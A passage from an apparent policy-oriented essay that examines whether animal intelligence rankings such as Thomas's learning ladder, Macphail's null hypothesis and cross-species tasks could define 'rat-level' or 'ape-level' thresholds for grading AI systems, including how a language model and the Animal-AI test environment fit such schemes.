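| Turtle | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |
| Fish | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |

Turtles got mixed labels because they behaved like rats on spatial problems and like fish on problems about colours or patterns. Pigeons behaved like fish only in visual probability learning. Bitterman concluded that, as one moves up the scale, "new modes of adjustment appear earlier in spatial than in visual contexts".

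This is the pattern a ladder needs. The ratlike labels fill each row from the left without a gap, so a reader can work out which ones an animal earned from how many it earned. The scheme would still have been a poor basis for the draft rule, because monkeys and rats have identical rows and no label above "ratlike" could separate a rat from an ape. It also separates animals poorly at the bottom, where cockroaches and earthworms, like the fish, failed to improve on spatial reversals.

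Fish did improve in later experiments. Bitterman reported in 1975 that goldfish trained on 24 red-green reversals usually got no better, but that two groups improved under modified procedures. One group had to strike a white target before each choice appeared, and the other saw a light of the correct colour while eating the reward. More results of this kind followed, and by 1986 Thomas wrote that reptiles and fish had shown some improvement on both spatial and visual reversals, so the apparent difference between classes of vertebrate had disappeared. Macphail describes the claim that goldfish never improve as "now retracted". Karson et al. (2003) found that cuttlefish, which are invertebrates, also improve over serial reversals.

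If a regulator had used serial reversal to define "rat-level" in 1965, a goldfish would have been below the threshold that year and above it ten years later. Its classification would have changed because someone had added a coloured light to the test, not because goldfish had become more capable.

Bitterman still suspected that goldfish and pigeons improved for different reasons, and he had some evidence. Part of a pigeon's improvement comes from forgetting. Early in the series, a pigeon begins each reversal with a strong preference for the previously rewarded colour, which gets in the way. Later it tends to lose that preference between reversals, so it has less to unlearn. When experimenters tested memory after each problem, the pigeons' retention began nearly perfect and got worse, while the goldfish's stayed the same. Bitterman also noted that nobody had demonstrated random matching in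 a normal mammal, although it had appeared in rats that had lost much of their cortex at an early age. So there may well be real differences between the animals, but not the simple ones that the labels suggested.

A very simple program shows how badly the scheme could go wrong with machines. Suppose the program always chooses whichever option was rewarded last time. It makes exactly one error after each of twenty reversals. A rat usually makes more, but the scheme classes the program as fishlike because it never improves. In probability learning, the scheme classes it as ratlike because it follows a system instead of choosing at random. No animal in the table has that combination, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the program is part rat and part fish.

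### Thomas's eight kinds of learning

In *Evolution of Intelligence*, Thomas (1980), at the University of Georgia, built a ladder that ranks abilities rather than species. It has eight levels, based on Robert Gagné's list of types of human learning and on research into how people learn concepts. Thomas treats intelligence as the ability to learn and uses the highest level an animal reaches as an index of its intelligence.

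| Level | Name | What the subject learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Habituation | To ignore something that has no consequences | A snail stops withdrawing into its shell when somebody keeps tapping the table |
| 2 | Signal learning | To react to a signal | A dog salivates at a bell that has repeatedly come before food |
| 3 | Stimulus-response learning | To make a particular response for a reward | A rat presses a lever for food |
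| 4 | Chaining | To make several such responses in sequence | A rat presses a lever and then climbs a pole |
| 5 | Concurrent discriminations | To keep several separate right answers in memory | An animal chooses a circle over a square, and a triangle over an oval |
| 6 | Class concepts | To recognise new members of a class | A pigeon picks out trees in photographs |
| 7 | Conjunctive, disjunctive and conditional concepts | To combine classes using "and", "or" or "if … then" | A monkey chooses a matching pair of objects if it sees a triangle |
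| 8 | Biconditional concepts | To combine classes using "if and only if" | Matching pairs go with straight-edged shapes, and only with them |

Level 5 depends on how much an animal can remember. In data Thomas takes from the zoologist Bernhard Rensch, the best perch managed four discriminations at once, trout six, rats eight, zebras ten, and horses and elephants 20.

Level 6 requires more than memorising. A pigeon that has learned the right answers for twenty photographs of trees may know nothing about trees, so the examiner has to use new pictures and count only the first response to each. Thomas divides the level into absolute concepts, such as "tree", which apply to a thing considered alone, and relative concepts, such as "the odd one out", which require a comparison. The object that is odd in one trial may be one of the ordinary ones in the next.

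For level 7, Thomas and a colleague tested squirrel monkeys with a cue in a central window and a pair of objects on each side. Food was under the identical pair when the cue was a triangle and under the non-identical pair when it was a seven-sided figure. The objects changed on every trial. The monkeys learned this, and one could still choose correctly 16 seconds after the cue disappeared, but not after 32.

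A conditional rule works in one direction. For example, a whole number that ends in 0 is even, but an even number need not end in 0. A biconditional rule works in both directions, as in "a whole number is even if and only if it divides exactly by two". Thomas's design for level 8 therefore tests the rule both ways within one trial. The animal might see a straight-edged shape and have to choose the matching pair, then see a new matching pair and have to choose the straight-edged shape. A second rule, used alongside the first, links curved shapes with pairs that differ, so that a wrong answer is always available.

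The examiner fits the tasks to the species' senses, movements and appetites, keeps those features the same across levels, and raises the level until the animal fails. If an animal passes level 5 and fails level 6 with the same kinds of objects, movements and rewards, poor eyesight or lack of hunger is unlikely to explain the failure. Thomas ignores speed, and a 1954 experiment by Harold Fink shows why. Fink trained many species in a four-alley maze, allowing turtles 30 minutes per trial and dogs 1.3 minutes. All of them eventually learned it, but the eastern painted turtle ranked above the goat, rat, rabbit and cat overall. Thomas considers the useful result to be that every species could learn the maze, since the ranking mixes intelligence with age, hunger and many other factors.

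Thomas considers three other ladders in *The Assessment of Primate Intelligence*. Gregory Razran's has eleven levels, but Thomas found some of the definitions too vague to turn into equivalent tests for different species. Harry Harlow's ladder ranks tasks by the number of misleading cues the animal has to ignore, which Thomas thought promising but undeveloped. Adaptations of Jean Piaget's tests for children are hard to use with animals because some of the tests rely on the child explaining its answer. They would be hard to use with a language model for the opposite reason, since it can supply an explanation for any answer, including a wrong one.

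Thomas's scoring is a problem for legislators because a species' score can change when another species is tested. He adds decimals to separate species that reach the same level. If three species that stop at level 4 can chain 8, 12 and 21 responses, they score 4.08, 4.12 and 4.21. If a fourth species is then found to chain 108, it scores 4.108 and the others become 4.008, 4.012 and 4.021. Thomas says clearly that the scale is only ordinal, so the renumbering does no harm in research. But if a law set a cut-off of 4.1, two of the original species would meet it before the fourth was tested and fall below it afterwards.

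Macphail objected that nobody can accept the scheme "until experiments consistently report failures by certain species to master specific tasks". A monkey's success at level 7 doesn't show whether pigeons, if no one has tested them at that level, would fail. To rank pigeons lower, experimenters would have to show that they fail repeatedly under varied conditions. Macphail thought no one had convincingly shown such a difference between any two non-human vertebrates, and proposed assuming that all of them are equally intelligent until someone does.

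Thomas replied in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* (1987) that journals are reluctant to publish negative results. He had given rats 300 problems, each with five trials, in which they had to pick the odd object out. Early in training, the rats began to beat chance on the second trial of a new problem, so they could evidently tell the objects apart and wanted the reward. But they stayed at chance on the first trial throughout. They were quickly learning which object was rewarded in each problem, and showed no sign of grasping oddity. A journal rejected the study for reasons unrelated to its methods, and the editor and one reviewer mentioned the negative result.

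Thomas's complaint is fair, but it only explains why the evidence is missing, and he conceded that the data had not yet refuted Macphail. Evidence is scarcest for the highest levels. In 1986 he wrote that scientists had studied hardly any animals except monkeys and apes at those levels. By 2016 he knew of evidence for level 8 only in humans, and of no conclusive test of conditional or biconditional concepts in other animals, which casts some doubt on his own earlier results with monkeys. A regulator could probably place "ape-level" at level 7 or above, but could not say what its upper limit is.

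Macphail's demand is easier to meet with AI than with animals. Testing rats on 300 problems takes months, whereas a developer can test a model on thousands of variations overnight and publish every failure. An animal-equivalent grade may therefore rest on weaker evidence about the animal than about the AI.

### A language model on Thomas's ladder

Suppose an examiner grades one of today's leading language models. The model's responses depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed in ordinary use. For each reply, the software feeds the model the whole conversation so far. The argument that follows is based on these facts and on what such models can plainly do, not on an experiment.

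Thomas's rule justifies testing the model in text, which suits it as pecking suits a pigeon. For level 8, the examiner could replace the shapes with words. The rule would be that matching pairs go with animals and differing pairs with plants, but the examiner never states it and says only whether each choice was right. The cue might be "heron", with the options "plate plate" and "plate spoon". Then the direction reverses, so that the cue is "fork fork" and the options are "otter" and "fern". Every trial uses new words, and only the first answer in each trial counts. A leading model would pick up the rule after a few examples, since these models can prove theorems and mathematical proofs often use "if and only if".

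So the model reaches the top level in text, above anything that Thomas credits to a non-human animal. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the basic operations of computers are the logical operations of levels 6 to 8, as Thomas pointed out in the primate paper. A logic gate costing a few pence gives an output if and only if its two inputs match. Thomas's test also requires at least one of the things being related to be a class, such as "animal", with new members on each trial. The gate would fail that requirement, but language models are good at handling such classes.

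Levels 3 to 7 also give the model little difficulty. It can learn from feedback to answer "blue" to a certain cue, perform two operations in order, or hold a long list of arbitrary pairs in the conversation. At level 5, both the model and a spreadsheet would easily beat the elephant's 20 pairs.

Level 2 is awkward to apply to language models. Pavlov's dogs already salivated at food, and training made them salivate at a bell too. A language model has no obvious equivalent to salivation. An examiner could perhaps use refusal, by repeatedly pairing a nonsense word with dangerous requests and then checking whether the word alone makes the model more guarded. But Gagné's definition calls for a "general, diffuse response", and experts could argue at length about whether a guarded answer is one.

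Habituation is the most basic level, but it is the hardest for the model to pass. A model with fixed weights cannot habituate across separate conversations. If a thousand people each began a conversation by telling it that a printer had just beeped, each possible reply would be as likely in the last conversation as in the first, because the weights would be the same. A snail would stop reacting to a repeated stimulus long before the thousandth time.

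The model might appear to habituate within a single conversation. If the user mentions a beep before every question, the model may comment once or twice and then ignore it, because the earlier mentions are in the text it receives. Whether this counts as habituation depends on how strictly the examiner defines the term. Thomas refers to a standard list of nine characteristics, including recovery of the reaction after a rest. A week's pause between two messages makes no difference to the model unless the software writes the time into the conversation. If told that a week had passed, the model might react afresh, but it would be responding to information about a rest it had not had.

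The answer also depends on whether the examiner is grading the model or the product built on it. Many products built on language models save notes from one conversation to the next. A product that saved the note "ignore the printer" would habituate in a loose sense, even though the model inside it could not. The draft rule applies to an AI system, which presumably means the product, so a developer could change the result for level 1 by switching the notes off.

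Thomas's scheme assumes that the lower levels are "generally" prerequisites for the higher ones, so an examiner can report one number and skip most of the tests. The assumption is fairly safe for animals, because even very simple invertebrates habituate and all the vertebrates studied so far seem to manage levels 1 to 3. But Thomas called his placing of habituation at the bottom of the ladder tentative, and he was unsure whether an animal needs signal learning for stimulus-response learning.

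These minor doubts become major when the system being graded is a language model. If the regulator grades by the highest level passed, the model scores 8 and its developer needs a licence. If the regulator instead counts up from level 1 and stops at the first failure, a model that fails level 1 scores nothing, ranks below the snail, and doesn't have to be registered by its developer.

Part of the ladder still holds, because some levels contain others by definition. Chains, at level 4, and concurrent discriminations both consist of stimulus-response links, so both require level 3. The concepts at levels 7 and 8 are relations that involve at least one class from level 6. These dependencies are logical, so they apply to machines as well as animals. But the definition of "if and only if" does not require that its user can habituate to a noise. Any connection between those two abilities would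 be an empirical fact about animals.

The regulator could therefore drop levels 1 and 2 and start at stimulus-response learning. The model would then pass every remaining level, but so would every other leading model and probably many small, cheap ones, and they would all receive the same grade.

Thomas proposed dividing level 8, the top of his scale, into sublevels with increasingly complicated rules, such as "A and B, if and only if C or D", and suggested that such rules could distinguish between people. They could presumably distinguish between language models too. But without an animal that has reached even the simplest form of level 8, the sublevels would have no reference species, so a regulator could use them to test logic but not to assign an animal equivalent.

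## Checking that the reference animals really differ

The draft rule assumes that an ape is more capable than a rat, and a rat more capable than an insect, on whatever test the regulator chooses. Bitterman's goldfish failed to improve over reversals until he changed the procedure, which is a reason to check that assumption. If the order of the animals depends on the test, the experiments the regulator happened to read could determine whether a developer needs a licence or only a registration form. Psychologists have argued about the order for decades, and much of the argument has been about Macphail's proposal to assume that no such order exists among non-human vertebrates.

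### Macphail's null hypothesis

In a 1985 paper, Macphail proposed that there are "neither quantitative nor qualitative differences among the intellects of non-human vertebrates". This was a null hypothesis, an assumption of no difference that a researcher keeps until the evidence rules it out, and he arrived at it by surveying the research on vertebrates for a 1982 book. Two species would differ qualitatively if one had a mental mechanism that the other lacked, and quantitatively if both had the mechanism but one used it more efficiently, for instance by learning faster. He attributed humans' superior intellect to an ability to acquire language that no other species has.

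Macphail accepted that species get different scores, but he thought the gaps could be explained by contextual variables, which are features of the test situation that change a score without changing the ability tested. A goldfish may do worse than a rat because it is less hungry, sees the panels less clearly or finds the response more awkward. Treating the two animals alike doesn't solve the problem, since nobody knows how many hours without food would make a goldfish as hungry as a rat. Bitterman proposed systematic variation, in which the experimenter retests the failing species at many levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them, and the other species succeeds across a wide range, hunger is probably not the explanation and the experimenter can move on to the next variable. Macphail observed that researchers have rarely done this because it takes so long.

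One of Macphail's cases shows how an apparent difference between species can disappear with further experiments. Rats that had run down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed down sharply when the reward dropped to 16, and ended up slower than rats that had only ever had 16. Goldfish that had swum for 40 worms did not slow down when the reward dropped to four. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations about rewards and goldfish don't. But in several experiments, rats did not end up slower than the comparison group when the reward changed from a strong sugar solution to a weak one. Bitterman also later found that goldfish can learn to associate one stimulus with another, the ability he had thought they lacked.

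Macphail's scepticism also led to a successful prediction. In 1981, experimenters reported that pigeons were worse than rats at collecting food from a radial maze, which has several arms leading off a central area. An efficient animal avoids the arms it has already emptied. Macphail suspected that the procedure explained the pigeons' poor results. In 1985, other experimenters made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the original study.

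The argument is weak because it can be extended to any result. Macphail admitted that "there is no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables", so if a fish fails under fifty sets of conditions, a defender of the null hypothesis can always suggest a fifty-first. Macphail demanded repeated failures under varied conditions, but this doesn't settle the matter because he didn't say how many there had to be. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, sensibly limit the excuses by treating some contextual variables as much more plausible than others. An animal could well fail because the apparatus stops it from seeing the stimulus properly, but probably not because the stimulus is a slightly different size.

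A regulator who sets separate rat and ape levels is claiming that the two animals differ, and so can't keep the null hypothesis of no difference for years, as a scientist can with little consequence. A developer who objected to paying for a licence could cite Macphail, and the regulator would then have to produce evidence of the difference.

### The learning-set ranking

For a while, psychologists seemed to have that evidence. In 1949 Harry Harlow published a way of measuring how well animals learn to learn. A monkey sees two objects, one of which has food underneath. After a few trials with that pair, the experimenter starts a new problem with two new objects. Medin (1972) points out that the first trial of each problem can only provide information, because the monkey can't know which new object hides the food. From the second trial on, a monkey that has understood the routine can be right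 every time by keeping to its first choice if it found food and switching if it didn't. Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 problems and gradually got better at new ones, an improvement he called a learning set.

Later researchers mostly used six trials per problem and reported the percentage of correct choices on trial 2, where guessing gives 50%. Thomas (2019), in *Learning to learn*, recounts how researchers came to rank species by this score. In 1965 J. M. Warren published a graph of six species. A rhesus monkey did best, with 85% correct after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel tied for last with 60% after 1,800. By 1970 Hodos had a graph of 16 species. A child with an IQ of 136 ranked first, with 100% after 100 problems, and the tree shrew ranked last, still at 50% after 1,000.

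This ranking would appeal to a regulator because it offers one procedure, one number and a familiar order with a human at the top. But Warren, who had started the practice, gave it up in 1974. The animals had to tell objects apart by looking, and he noted that primates surpass most other mammals in colour vision, depth perception and sharpness of sight. He saw no way to know how much of the other species' poor performance was due to their eyes.

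Rats rely heavily on smell, so Bailey and Thomas (1998) tested three rats with odours instead of objects, using 60 problems with ping-pong balls that smelled of different food flavourings. By Thomas's account, the rats averaged 87% correct on trial 2 in problems 16 to 30, and 81% over problems 16 to 60. The comparison with Warren's 60% is rough, because there were only three rats and they had to find the ball with the odd smell rather than choose between two objects. Still, they did far better after a few dozen problems than Warren's rat did after 1,800.

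Hodos, who had drawn the 16-species graph, later worked with Slotnick and Hanford on *Can Rats Acquire an Olfactory Learning Set?* (2000). They used pairs of odours, which makes their experiment closer to Harlow's. They trained one group of rats on many different pairs and a control group on the same pair repeatedly. The first group made almost no errors on new pairs. The control rats were nearly perfect on their own pair but performed at chance on their first trials with new odours. Familiarity with the apparatus therefore can't explain the first group's success, and those rats had probably learned a general rule.

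Suppose a regulator had defined the rat's level by its score on trial 2. An AI system that scored 75% would be well above the rat if the rats had been tested with objects, but below it if they had been tested with odours. The odour data would also make the rat about equal to Warren's monkey. Thomas adds that the odour results also raise serious questions about earlier correlations between learning-set scores and measures of the brain.

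Mackintosh, Wilson and colleagues (1985) argued in *Differences in Mechanisms of Intelligence Among Vertebrates* that research of this kind had failed to convince sceptics because it tried to rank a wide range of species using a single type of experiment. A regulator could add more tasks, but that would make the ranking more secure only if the tasks produced similar rankings.

### A task on which fish beat apes

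Some tasks clearly rank the animals differently. The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites and mucus off larger fish, called clients. Clients that live nearby will wait their turn, but those passing through will go to another cleaner if they aren't served immediately, so a wrasse eats more if it serves the visitors first.

Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this into an experiment now known as the ephemeral reward task. The animal sees two plates with different patterns and the same food. If it eats first from the "permanent" plate, the experimenter takes the other plate away. If it eats first from the "ephemeral" plate, it can eat from both. Once an animal had learned to choose the ephemeral plate first, the experimenters swapped the plates' roles to see whether it could adjust.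 Animals had up to 100 trials in each version.

| Group | Learned the task | Learned the swapped version |
|---|---|---|
| Adult cleaner wrasse | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Chimpanzees | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Orang-utans | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The monkeys and orang-utans in the last column had first learned the original task under modified conditions. The apes' low scores there may be a poor measure of their intelligence, because apes are usually good at reversals. Salwiczek and colleagues thought the apes were frustrated. The experimenters had cut the wait between trials from five minutes to 90 seconds to get the apes to finish a session. By the later sessions, the apes were hitting or grabbing the trays and often refusing to take part.

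Only one juvenile wrasse learned the original task, and it failed the swapped version. Juveniles meet far fewer client fish than adults, so practice probably explains much of the adults' success. An adult cleaner has more than 2,000 encounters with clients a day, while the primates had grown up in captivity with regular meals.

Practice on a reef can't be the whole explanation, however, because Pepperberg and Hartsfield found that grey parrots also learn the task easily. They suggested that monkeys struggle because they have two hands and may try to reach for both plates at once, whereas a fish or a parrot has one mouth and must choose. Capuchins did better when they chose on a screen with a joystick, which supports this explanation.

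In *The Ephemeral Reward Task*, Zentall, Case and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on pigeons, which also have only a beak to choose with. The pigeons came to prefer the wrong option, the permanent one. Simple reward learning may explain why. A pigeon that tries each option once eats from the permanent one on both trials, but from the ephemeral one on only one. When the experimenters removed this imbalance by changing the colour of the permanent option after an ephemeral choice, the pigeons chose the two about equally. Rats also showed no preference after more than 800 trials.

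Then Zentall and colleagues made the animals wait 20 seconds between choosing and getting the first piece of food. Pigeons trained this way chose correctly 90% of the time by the end of 400 trials, and rats improved in much the same way. A control group of pigeons that waited 20 seconds before choosing did not learn the task. The benefit of delaying the food is surprising because delaying a reward usually slows learning. One explanation is that immediate food encourages an impulsive choice. Another is that the second piece seems unconnected with the choice when it comes a second or two after the first, but after a 20-second wait the two pieces seem to come almost together.

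So whether pigeons and rats can learn this task depends on a delay that few people would have expected to matter. The results don't prove Macphail right, because wrasse and parrots learned much faster and without the delay, which looks like a quantitative difference. But that difference conflicts with the draft rule, since a regulator who used the original procedure would rank a reef fish above the chimpanzee. Humans might not fit the usual order either, because Mueller, Peng and Zentall (2023) contrast the quick-learning wrasse and parrots with other species, including humans.

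### Self-control in 36 species

Results from single tasks are easily overturned, but a large study that uses the same procedure for every species might do better. The best-known attempt is *The Evolution of Self-Control*, in which Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species, including great apes, monkeys, lemurs, dogs, elephants and several kinds of bird.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, an experimenter lets the animal find food several times under the same container, then moves the food to a different container while the animal watches. The animal passes if it resists going back to the old container. In the second, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, and then gets a transparent one. To pass, it must still go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the side.

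Species with larger brains did better, and the great apes did best. Absolute brain size predicted scores better than brain size relative to body size. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that live in larger groups did not. These correlations across dozens of species allow many exceptions, and a regulator who named only three reference species could easily pick an exception.

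Some birds were exceptions. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws, which performed as well as great apes. The ravens made no mistakes, although their brains weigh less than a twentieth as much as a chimpanzee's.

Other experiments showed that experience affects the scores. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2016) suspected that many animals failed the container task because they weren't used to following a human hand. They trained some New Caledonian crows to track food as a person moved it, and these crows were then more likely to pass than crows that had practised an unrelated task. Jayden van Horik and colleagues (2018) found that pheasants that had already met one kind of transparent barrier did better on another. The pheasants' scores on the two kinds of task were also barely related, which casts doubt on whether both measure self-control.

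Jelbert's and van Horik's results make it hard to say how much of a species' score is self-control and how much is familiarity with hands or clear plastic, both of which a zoo chimpanzee has probably seen a lot. The results don't show that all 36 species have equal self-control.

Groups of laboratories have since begun to pool their animals. In 2022, the ManyPrimates project reported on a test of whether 421 primates from 41 species could remember where an experimenter had hidden food. Closely related species tended to score similarly, and ancestry explained more of the pattern than diet or social life did. This is some evidence that groups of primates differ in stable ways. In 2025, the ManyBirds project published a study of how long more than 1,400 birds from 136 species hesitated to take familiar food next to an unfamiliar object, and found consistent differences between species. Such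 wariness can affect scores on almost any test that uses new equipment, so a cautious species may score low on all of them even if it is intelligent.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Colombo and Scarf reviewed more than thirty years of research to check Macphail's hypothesis that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. They concluded that these animals do differ, but only in degree.

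Their best example is matching. An animal sees a sample picture, then two more, and gets food for choosing the one that is the same as the sample. The experimenter then switches to new pictures to test whether the animal has learned a general rule. Monkeys pass this test after training with just two pictures. Pigeons failed it for years, until experimenters found two changes that helped. One was to make the pigeon peck the sample 20 times before the other pictures appeared, which seems to make it treat the sample as something separate. The other was to train with three pictures instead of two, which raises the number of possible displays from four to twelve. A pigeon can memorise the right response to each of four displays, but a rule becomes more useful when there are twelve.

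With both changes, the pigeons' results were indistinguishable from the monkeys'. After the appropriate training, both species could handle a new colour together with a new shape, but neither could handle two new shapes after training that included colours.

Honeybees are a bigger problem for the draft rule. Bees that learned matching in a Y-shaped maze transferred it to new visual stimuli and then from one sense to another. According to Colombo and Scarf, nobody had shown that transfer between senses in a non-human primate. If the regulator defined the ape level by that test, it would have no ape data to work from, even though bees have already passed.

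Colombo and Scarf still think that species differ in degree. Monkeys and chimpanzees learn many tasks easily, while a pigeon often needs the experimenter to set up the task in a particular way. They suggest that animals differ in intelligence mainly in how much the experimenter has to allow for contextual variables, which reflects how flexible the animal's behaviour is. On that view, the pigeon's need for 20 pecks and a third picture is a measure of its intelligence.

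The number of adjustments an animal needs would be hard to turn into a grade, because it depends partly on how close the first version of the test was to the animal's way of life. The people who design the tests are primates, so their first versions probably suit other primates better. Rats needed one large adjustment, from objects to odours, to do well at learning sets. A psychologist who had started with odours would have needed to adjust the test for monkeys instead.

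Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, make a stronger case for real differences by deriving a prediction from Macphail's explanation. If contextual variables cause all the gaps between species, the gaps should generally grow with evolutionary distance, because distantly related animals differ more in their senses and habits, which should make those variables harder to control. But great apes, crows and parrots do well on many of the same tasks, while closer relatives of each fail them, even though birds and mammals split long ago.

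Their examples include these:

- **Tracking a hidden object.** Apes, parrots and members of the crow family can work out where food went after it moved inside a closed container. Ring doves and four species of lemur can't, although the lemurs succeed when they can see the food move.
- **Reasoning by exclusion.** When one of two cups turns out to be empty, apes, parrots and members of the crow family infer that the food is in the other. Some capuchins do too, but squirrel monkeys fail, and the ability seems to be absent in rats, golden hamsters and tree shrews.
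- **Judging odds.** Great apes and the kea, a New Zealand parrot, compare the proportions of good and bad items in two jars. Capuchins seem to just avoid the jar with the most bad items.

The lemurs are the most persuasive case because they succeeded when the movement was visible, which shows that they could see the food, wanted it and could reach it. A Macphail supporter could still object that the tests the animals failed need to be varied more systematically, and the history of pigeon research partly supports that objection. But they would also have to explain why the same hidden flaw in the tests affects lemurs and doves but not ravens.

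Most experts seem to have settled on a view close to Colombo and Scarf's. In *Macphail Revisited*, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) summarised a collection of new papers on the subject and found that virtually all accepted that there are no differences of kind, while most accepted differences of degree. But the agreement may not be that complete. One paper in the collection compared humans, macaques and crows on identical tests of judging the number of items in a display. It found systematic differences in accuracy, and argued from the wider research that some vertebrates can't make flexible judgements of absolute number at all, which would be a difference of kind. Bastos and Taylor thought that researchers might not have tested the question enough to decide it.

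Even a real difference of degree may not give a fixed order. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017) tested whether magpies could tell "same" from "different" with pictures they had never seen. The magpies improved as the number of training pictures grew, and with 128 they did as well on new pictures as on old ones. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* compares nutcrackers, another member of the crow family, with monkeys and pigeons. The nutcrackers had an early advantage and the pigeons an early disadvantage, but all of them learned the concept fully with roughly 64 to 128 pictures. A ranking based on early results would therefore disappear with further training.

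The reference animals form only a partial order, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked. Apes are better than rats at reasoning by exclusion and can probably apply what they learn more widely, so the top two grades of the draft rule are in a defensible order for some abilities. Crows and parrots perform about as well as apes on several tests, so "ape-level" could just as well be "raven-level". The order at the bottom of the scale is less secure. Honeybees pass matching tests, while Thomas's rats never showed that they understood oddity, a closely related idea. The test procedure may again explain the rats' failure, but the result is poor support for a rule that puts every insect below every rat.

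Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, also point out that several species are highly specialised and show exceptional skill in a narrow area. Bastos and Taylor report that, within the crow family, species that store food beat those that don't on a spatial memory task, but not on one about colours. The ranking therefore depends on the ability tested, even among close relatives.

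### Which rat, and which ape?

Chimpanzees also vary a great deal from one another, which phrases like "the chimpanzee's score" obscure. In the ephemeral reward task, two of the four chimpanzees learned within 100 trials, and the other two never learned, even after the experimenters changed the procedure. Colombo and Scarf describe a similar spread in tests of symmetry, in which an animal learns to choose a certain shape when it sees a certain colour and then has to choose the colour when it sees the shape. One of three chimpanzees passed in one experiment, and two of six monkeys passed in another.

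Small samples make this worse. If two out of four chimpanzees pass a test, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of all chimpanzees that would pass runs from about 7% to 93%, which fits almost any claim about what chimpanzees can typically do. Even the wrasse's result, six passes out of six, is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

Testing more animals would make each species' average more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the variation within each species. In the invented table of scores, the rat gets 60 for switching when the rewarded choice changes, and the ape gets 80. Suppose these are averages, and individual scores in each species follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A randomly chosen rat would then outscore a randomly chosen ape about one time in six, despite the 20-point difference between the averages.

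Upbringing affects an animal's score, as do luck and inheritance. Adult cleaner wrasse from socially complex parts of a reef do better on the ephemeral reward task than adults from simpler surroundings, so this species, which beat chimpanzees on the task, doesn't have one fixed score either. A regulator using chimpanzees as a reference would have to specify which ones, because a chimpanzee that has spent years in a research centre, watching human hands and reaching around clear plastic, may set a much higher standard than one recently caught in the wild.

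## Giving animals and machines comparable tests

Once a regulator has chosen its reference animals, it has to give them and the AI system the same test. Differences in eyesight, movement and motivation already make it hard to compare two animals fairly. Comparing an animal with a chatbot is harder still, because a chatbot has no eyes, legs or appetite. Testers have to give it substitutes, and which ones they choose affects its score.

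Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. A good pianist wearing thick gloves performs badly but is as competent as ever. The draft rule grades systems by "capability", which presumably means competence, but an examiner can only observe performance and has to infer competence from it.

### Failures caused by the test

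Dogs once seemed to lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of things out of sight. In the test that Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog that the container is now empty. Dogs did not reliably find the reward. Later research showed that the container distracted them and that they tracked it instead of the reward. Studies using several other measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. Lemurs and doves ranked below apes and parrots because they failed a similar test, and their results may also be worth re-examining.

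Earlier language models made mistakes with large numbers for a comparable reason. Voudouris and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to tokenisation, the step in which software cuts text into chunks, called tokens, that the model treats as single symbols. If the software cuts numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 becomes 890 and 12. To add these numbers on paper, people line up the final digits, but here the final 7 is a token by itself and the final 2 is inside the token 12. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' scores rose a lot. The old mistakes are a poor guide to today's leading models, which can prove theorems, although that is not direct evidence of how well they do long additions without a calculator.

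A fair adjustment to a test removes an obstacle without doing the task. For example, an experimenter can remove a container that distracts a dog, because the dog still has to find the food by itself. But a language model that is given a calculator no longer has to do the sums itself, so we learn little about the model from its score.

### A virtual laboratory

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a 3D simulation that is the most thorough attempt to give AI systems the tests psychologists give to animals. The AI agent is a ball one unit wide in a fenced square arena 40 units across. It can roll forwards or backwards and turn six degrees at a time, and it sees through a single camera and senses its own speed. Experimenters add ramps, tunnels, boxes to push, walls that may be transparent, and U-shaped and L-shaped blocks that can serve as tools.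 Green and yellow balls represent food. If the agent touches a red ball or a red patch of floor, it loses points and the attempt ends. On an orange patch, it loses points for as long as it stays there. It also loses a little at every step, which mimics the hunger of a laboratory animal deprived of food before a test.

Psychologists can usually assume that an animal moves, recognises shapes and wants food. An AI agent starts with none of this, so Beyret and colleagues gave developers a "playground", containing the arena and all its objects, where they could train agents however they liked. Beyret and colleagues also gave the agent a simple body, a ball without limbs, so that poor limb control wouldn't hide its other abilities. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) thought this body was too simple because it can't be used to test bodily coordination. *Articulated Animal AI* presents their four-legged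 agent and a test of walking over rough ground, but reports no scores.

The original test set has 300 tasks in ten categories, with three versions of each task. The organisers kept all of them secret until their 2019 competition was over, so nobody could train an agent on them. According to Beyret and colleagues, nematode worms can solve some of the easier tests, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees can solve the hardest. However, the animals solved physical tests and did not have to steer a ball around a screen.

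In one of the object permanence tasks, the agent first sees a green ball in the middle of a red patch of floor. Entering the patch would end the attempt, so the agent can't fetch the ball yet. The lights then go out (the program sends the agent a black image), and the ball rolls behind a wall on the left. When the lights come back on, an agent that has worked out where the ball must be can go round the wall and touch the ball, which earns points in proportion to the ball's size and ends the task.

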